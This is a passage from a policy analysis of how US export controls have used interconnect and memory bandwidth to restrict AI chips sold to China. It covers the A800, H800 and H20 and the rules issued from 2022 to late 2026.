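| 600 GB/s was the wrong number | BIS wanted to "close loopholes" | No |
| Interconnect bandwidth was the wrong parameter | BIS removed it after analysing the old rule's effect on national security | No |
| Technology had moved | BIS cited "recent technological developments" | Yes |

None of the serving officials quoted above said that 600 was the wrong number. Their reference to "loopholes" and the department's wish to restrict the A800 could mean that it was, or that the number was sensible but interconnect bandwidth was a poor thing to measure.

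BIS removed the bandwidth test when it could have lowered the threshold instead, which is the best evidence that it had lost confidence in the parameter. It had evidently stopped trusting bandwidth as a way to exempt powerful chips. But BIS did not write that bandwidth was a poor measure of a chip's usefulness for training, and it was still interested in capping the bandwidth of groups of chips.

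Officials made the third admission freely. It is the least embarrassing because it implies that the 2022 rule was right for its time, but it also explains the A800 least well, since that chip contained no new technology. Kendler's point about frontier models does not help explain it either. Larger models usually need more chips that exchange more data, so if slower links were a serious handicap in 2022, they should have become a worse one as models grew. Better methods for training over slow links would be relevant, but none of these officials mentioned them.

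Congressional testimony might contain a blunter statement. In the October press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security referred readers to testimony by Alan Estevez, the under secretary who led the bureau, from 28 February 2023, and by Kendler from 31 May and 20 July. It cited this testimony for information about its general approach to China's military modernisation, not to explain why it dropped the interconnect condition. Kendler's July appearance was before the House select committee, whose chairman and senior Democrat wrote to Raimondo eight days later to ask for a lower limit.

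### What Estevez said after leaving office

Estevez, by then a former official, told The Wire China in 2026 that he and Raimondo both believed "there's a time limit on how good these controls are going to be". He did not say that the 2022 chip limit had been a mistake.

He explained the time limit by saying that Chinese companies would find ways around the controls and eventually make comparable chips themselves. Neither reason explains the gap in the 2022 rule. Nvidia, an American company, could design the A800 within weeks because the rule allowed it.

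Estevez also described a checklist that officials went through before imposing major controls. They asked what they were trying to achieve and whether the control was likely to achieve it, "or are we kidding ourselves?" The interconnect condition did badly on that second question. Officials then considered enforcement, the impact on industry, the need for allies and the likely retaliation. When the interviewer asked whether the controls had had inadvertent consequences, Estevez talked about China's ambitions in AI and did not mention the chips that American companies had redesigned.

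### What officials said in October 2022

The argument that the 600 GB/s limit was a deliberate first setting depends mainly on what officials said before it failed. On 13 October 2022, Kendler said publicly that BIS had "scoped these measures narrowly" to have the least possible effect on commerce, and had written them to apply only to the most advanced chips and supercomputers "that exist today". She also explained that a restricted chip had to be both very powerful and "capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips", so the double condition was deliberate.

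Estevez spoke two weeks later at an event hosted by the Center for a New American Security, which published a transcript, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). He said "We're not done" and "as technology moves, we're going to stay with it." Asked about allies, he called the American action "a down payment for what we're going to do". On 2 November, Kendler told a BIS advisory committee that the bureau makes changes "where we see gaps or the need for updates".

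Officials made the October remarks before Nvidia began selling the A800 in November, so they were not excusing a publicly known failure. They had always said they would revise the controls.

But these promises were very general. Estevez was talking partly about other technologies, and Kendler's October promise to revise controls "as needed" came in reply to questions about whether BIS would restrict more types of chip. Neither said that the 600 GB/s limit was provisional. When a Financial Times reporter asked Estevez what he would change if he were writing the rule again, he talked about the restrictions on American citizens and residents who support Chinese chip factories, saying he "was not trying to go after the billing clerk."

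The form of the 2022 rule is also weak evidence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected to change any particular number. BIS issued it as an interim rule and invited comments on the scope of the chip control, but it also invited comments on the scope of its new controls on chipmaking equipment. In the 2023 preamble, BIS told a commenter that it had published the vast majority of its rules as direct final or interim final rules before an earlier reform of export controls.

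### Mistake or first setting

Apart from how quickly the A800 appeared, the strongest evidence of a mistake is that the rule did not match its stated purpose. Kendler said in the October 2022 briefing that the United States should no longer settle for a relative advantage in advanced chips but seek "as large of a lead as possible". Yet the rule exempted chips that train models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

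The exemption is also hard to explain as a favour to industry. Estevez said at the CNAS event that "we do not balance trade with national security", although he did consider whether China could buy an equivalent product elsewhere. If he meant this, and had known in October 2022 how useful the A800 would be, he should have wanted to restrict it from the start. But officials tend to state such principles more firmly than they apply them, and Kendler's remarks show that BIS did care about the effect on commerce.

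The two readings are compatible. BIS intended the control to be narrow and expected to revise its controls in some way. It had considered that a manufacturer might slow a chip's links to avoid the rule, since it wrote the 2022 test so that slowing them in software would not work. It still exempted chips with permanently slower links, so it seems to have accepted that such chips would be legal.

BIS probably overestimated how much the slower links would matter to a Chinese buyer. This would explain why it wrote that it had "learned" of nearly comparable chips, and why it let Nvidia sell the A800 for a year before acting. On this reading, BIS chose the 600 GB/s limit deliberately but based it on a poor estimate, and its general readiness to revise the controls does not improve that estimate.

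If BIS copied the A100's NVLink bandwidth, it may never have estimated how a slower version would perform. Kendler's phrase about chips "that exist today" fits that explanation well, though the evidence is indirect. A test based on existing chips can identify them accurately but still be easy to avoid with a new design.

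## Whether chip controls can do without a bandwidth limit

The 2023 rule left Nvidia nothing to gain from slowing a chip's links, so it limited the computing power of its next chip for China instead. That chip, the H20, launched in 2024 with a small fraction of the H800's computing power but full-speed links and faster memory. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, and based the requirement on bandwidth.

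That requirement covered both interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own memory. BIS had not used memory bandwidth to define restricted AI chips in either the 2022 or the 2023 rule.

### How the H20 stayed outside 3A090

Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The chip uses the H100's 814 mm² die with much of the processing capacity switched off, but the whole die area still counts, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.91.

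Both figures are about half the upper-tier thresholds that the Bureau of Industry and Security set in 2023. The H20 is closer to the lower tier. Its TPP is 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density enters that tier, and its density is 9 per cent below the 3.2 at which a chip with its TPP does. The H20 would have reached that density on a die of 740 mm² or less, so Nvidia needed the large die even though most of its computing power was left unused.

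| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | About 15,800 | About 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (NVLink only) | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |

If BIS had kept the 600 GB/s limit, the H20 would still have escaped control. Its interconnect bandwidth is well above that limit, but the 2022 test also required a compute score of at least 4,800, which the H20 doesn't reach. Nvidia could have sold a chip like the H20 in 2022, but had no reason to while it could offer the H800.

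### Why the H20 runs models better than it trains them

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and perform about two operations with each. Suppose a model has 40 billion parameters of one byte each. The H20 needs 10 milliseconds to read them but only about 0.3 milliseconds for the arithmetic, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. The H100 has more than six times the computing power, but it would take longer per token because its memory is slower.

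In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters. It also performs about six operations per parameter for each token, because it calculates corrections as well as predictions. As a result, the arithmetic takes far longer than reading the parameters.

| Task for the 40-billion-parameter model | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the parameters once | 10 ms | 12 ms |
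| Arithmetic to produce one token, at 8 bits | 0.27 ms | 0.04 ms |
| Arithmetic to train on 8,000 tokens, at 16 bits | 13 s | 1.9 s |

These times assume peak speeds that chips rarely reach in practice. A single chip could not hold everything needed to train this model, but splitting the work among several identical chips would leave the ratio about the same. A buyer would need six or seven H20s to train as fast as one H100.

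The H20's advantage in running models shrinks when a service answers many people at once, because a chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token. At about 37 users, the H20's arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters, and additional users slow it down. The H100 reaches that point at about 300 users. Verdict (2025), citing Bloomberg, similarly judged that the H20 does not match Nvidia's flagship chips in training but is suitable for running trained models.

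The H20's fast links help with both training models and running them. Chips that share a large model must exchange data for every token, even when the model is only answering questions. In training, fast links make it easier to compensate for weak chips by using more of them. Matching the computing power of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s, which would be expensive but possible for a large Chinese company.

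### The April 2025 licence requirement

Nvidia (2025) disclosed the new requirement in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The government had told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to export the H20 and "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof" to China. The requirement also applied to the other D:5 countries and to companies based in any of them. The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to the passage of the filing that TipRanks (2025) reproduced.

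The government imposed this requirement by informing companies directly, without changing 3A090. It apparently used the same kind of "is informed" letter it had reportedly used for the A100 and H100 in 2022. The public therefore knows the terms only from company disclosures. *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reports that AMD's MI308 was also restricted. In its quarterly results, Nvidia (2025) confirmed the requirement and reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

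Intel gave its Chinese customers actual numbers. The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, a wire report based on the Financial Times, lists three thresholds, any one of which was enough to require a licence:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
- input-output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more
- a total of 1,700 GB/s or more for the two together

The combined threshold covers chips with fairly high memory and input-output bandwidth. A chip with 1,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 800 GB/s of input-output bandwidth is below the two separate thresholds, but it requires a licence because its total of 1,800 GB/s is above the combined one.

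On these figures, the H20 fell under the requirement mainly because of its memory bandwidth, which at 4,000 GB/s is nearly three times the threshold. Its links total 1,028 GB/s (900 GB/s for NVLink and 128 GB/s for PCIe), just below the input-output threshold. A version with the same links but only 600 GB/s of memory bandwidth would have needed no licence, since its memory and links would total 1,628 GB/s.

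Intel's numbers do not exactly match Nvidia's wording. A chip with 2,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth exceeds Intel's threshold but has half the H20's memory bandwidth. Nvidia may have summarised the terms loosely, or the government may have given the two companies different terms.

Neither company disclosed a minimum level of computing power. Taken literally, the input-output threshold could cover a network switch chip, which moves large amounts of data but does hardly any AI arithmetic. The government presumably meant only AI processors, and may have included a minimum that the companies left out.

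Fortune (2025) reported that in late July, as part of a trade truce with China, the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales again. The chip's bandwidth had not changed since April, so the reversal is better evidence about trade policy than about how dangerous officials thought the chip was.

### The January 2026 review policy

BIS next used bandwidth in a formal rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau. To qualify for that review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. The second limit is on memory bandwidth, since DRAM is the memory that AI chips use to hold a model while they train or run it. A chip that reaches either ceiling still faces a presumption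 of denial.

BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1 per cent below the ceiling, and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. BIS seems to have fitted its thresholds to existing products again, this time so that they would qualify.

The H200 is therefore eligible for a licence even though it has more computing power and memory bandwidth than the H20, and the same interconnect bandwidth. In BIS (2026), the press release for the rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", but BIS did not claim that such chips had become harmless.

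BIS brought interconnect bandwidth back into its rules but set no limit on it. Applicants must report it, along with TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power use. Before export, an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips do not exceed the reported interconnect bandwidth, though it may test a sample from each batch. Because there is no limit, the figure does not determine whether an application gets case-by-case review, but officials could still consider it when deciding whether to approve one.

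BIS also supplied the definition that the commenter in Topic 21 had requested about three years earlier. It largely reused its 2022 wording, but the total now explicitly includes "connections over a system peripheral bus", such as PCIe. The total excludes traffic with other chips in the same package. Exporters must count any DRAM traffic as memory bandwidth if they do not count it as interconnect bandwidth, so a manufacturer cannot leave it out of both figures by rerouting it.

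The rule is also harder to exploit with a chip made specially for China. For each product, an applicant must show that the total TPP it exports to China and Macau is no more than half the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to such customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. A chip sold only in China would have an allowance of zero. BIS also says in its summary of the rule that eligible chips must have been on sale in the United States when it published the rule, but the certifications in the binding text do not include this requirement.

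### The test in force in December 2026

BIS tightened the controls again in November 2026 with an interim rule on remote access to AI chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists no new TPP or density thresholds for chips and no limit on interconnect bandwidth among the main changes. The table shows how BIS's published rules now treat an AI chip.

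| Question | Test | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chip in 3A090? | TPP and performance density, with the allowances for chips not meant for data centres | Not tested |
| Can an upper-tier chip get case-by-case review for export from the United States to China? | TPP below 21,000, memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and the certifications | Memory bandwidth has a ceiling; interconnect bandwidth has none |
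| Does a data centre serving Chinese companies need licensed chips? | More than 12 million TPP in total provided to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau | Not tested |

The data-centre threshold equals about 760 H200s or 2,400 A100s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had a total TPP of about 32 million, so a foreign data centre that rented an equivalent cluster to a Chinese company would be well over the threshold.

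This addresses aggregation more directly than performance density does, because BIS adds up the computing power that customers use. It still matters whether chips are connected, but not how fast the connections are. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", separate sites that operate as a single pool of computing power. So an operator cannot avoid the control by spreading a service over several connected buildings. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the control covers chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090 and related items. It would not cover a data centre full of chips too weak for those entries.

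BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added a separate control, paragraph 3A090.c, for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM used beside AI processors. It defines the restricted memory by bandwidth per square millimetre. The control applies to memory sold as a component and does not restrict a processor for having fast memory.

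The January 2026 rule does not mention the April 2025 requirement, and it is unclear whether that requirement still applies. If it does, the H20 needs a licence even though it is outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b.

Under the newer policy, the government approved sales of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee licensing data cited in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Approval does not guarantee delivery, though, and by mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

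### Two interpretations of bandwidth's return

One interpretation is that BIS went too far in 2023 by discarding its measure of how well chips work together, even though it worried that buyers would combine chips. Less than 18 months after the rule took effect, the government was using interconnect bandwidth again, and its stated reason was the risk that chips would be used in a supercomputer. By then Nvidia had sold the H20 in large numbers.

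BIS could have kept the bandwidth test in a different role, for example by also restricting any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s, whatever its performance density. That rule would have covered the H20 and many other chips suited to large clusters, but not most gaming cards, because their links are too slow. But Nvidia could have cut the H20's interconnect bandwidth to 599 GB/s. The chip would have been less useful in a large cluster but still very good at running models that fit on one chip. To restrict that version too, BIS would have needed a limit on memory bandwidth, which it had never had.

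The other interpretation is that bandwidth returned for a different purpose. In 2022 it narrowed the control, because a powerful chip was restricted only if its links were also fast, but in 2025 it widened the control, because a chip with modest computing power could need a licence for its bandwidth alone. The January 2026 memory ceiling also tightens the control, because it denies easier review to chips that would have qualified under the TPP ceiling alone.

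Whether a control requires both conditions or either one matters most when a manufacturer designs a chip to avoid it. If both are required, the manufacturer can fail whichever is easier, as Nvidia did when it reduced link speed and kept the computing power. It has to fail both if either is enough to restrict the chip. Under the terms Intel described, together with 3A090, Nvidia would have had to give up most of the H100's computing power and more than half its memory bandwidth. If it used nearly all of the memory allowance, it would have had at most about 300 GB/s left for links.

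This second interpretation fits the record better. None of the later measures exempts a powerful chip because its links are slow, as the 2022 test did with the A800 and H800. The H20 isn't evidence against removing that exemption, because the 2022 test wouldn't have covered it either.

The criticism that BIS went too far is still fair in a narrower sense. Because BIS left bandwidth out of 3A090 entirely, it had no published way to restrict a chip that was weak at arithmetic but well suited to running models or working in large groups. This was defensible in 2023, when BIS was mainly concerned with training and the H20's low computing power was a serious handicap. It is harder to defend if BIS also wants to limit how well Chinese companies can run the models they already have.
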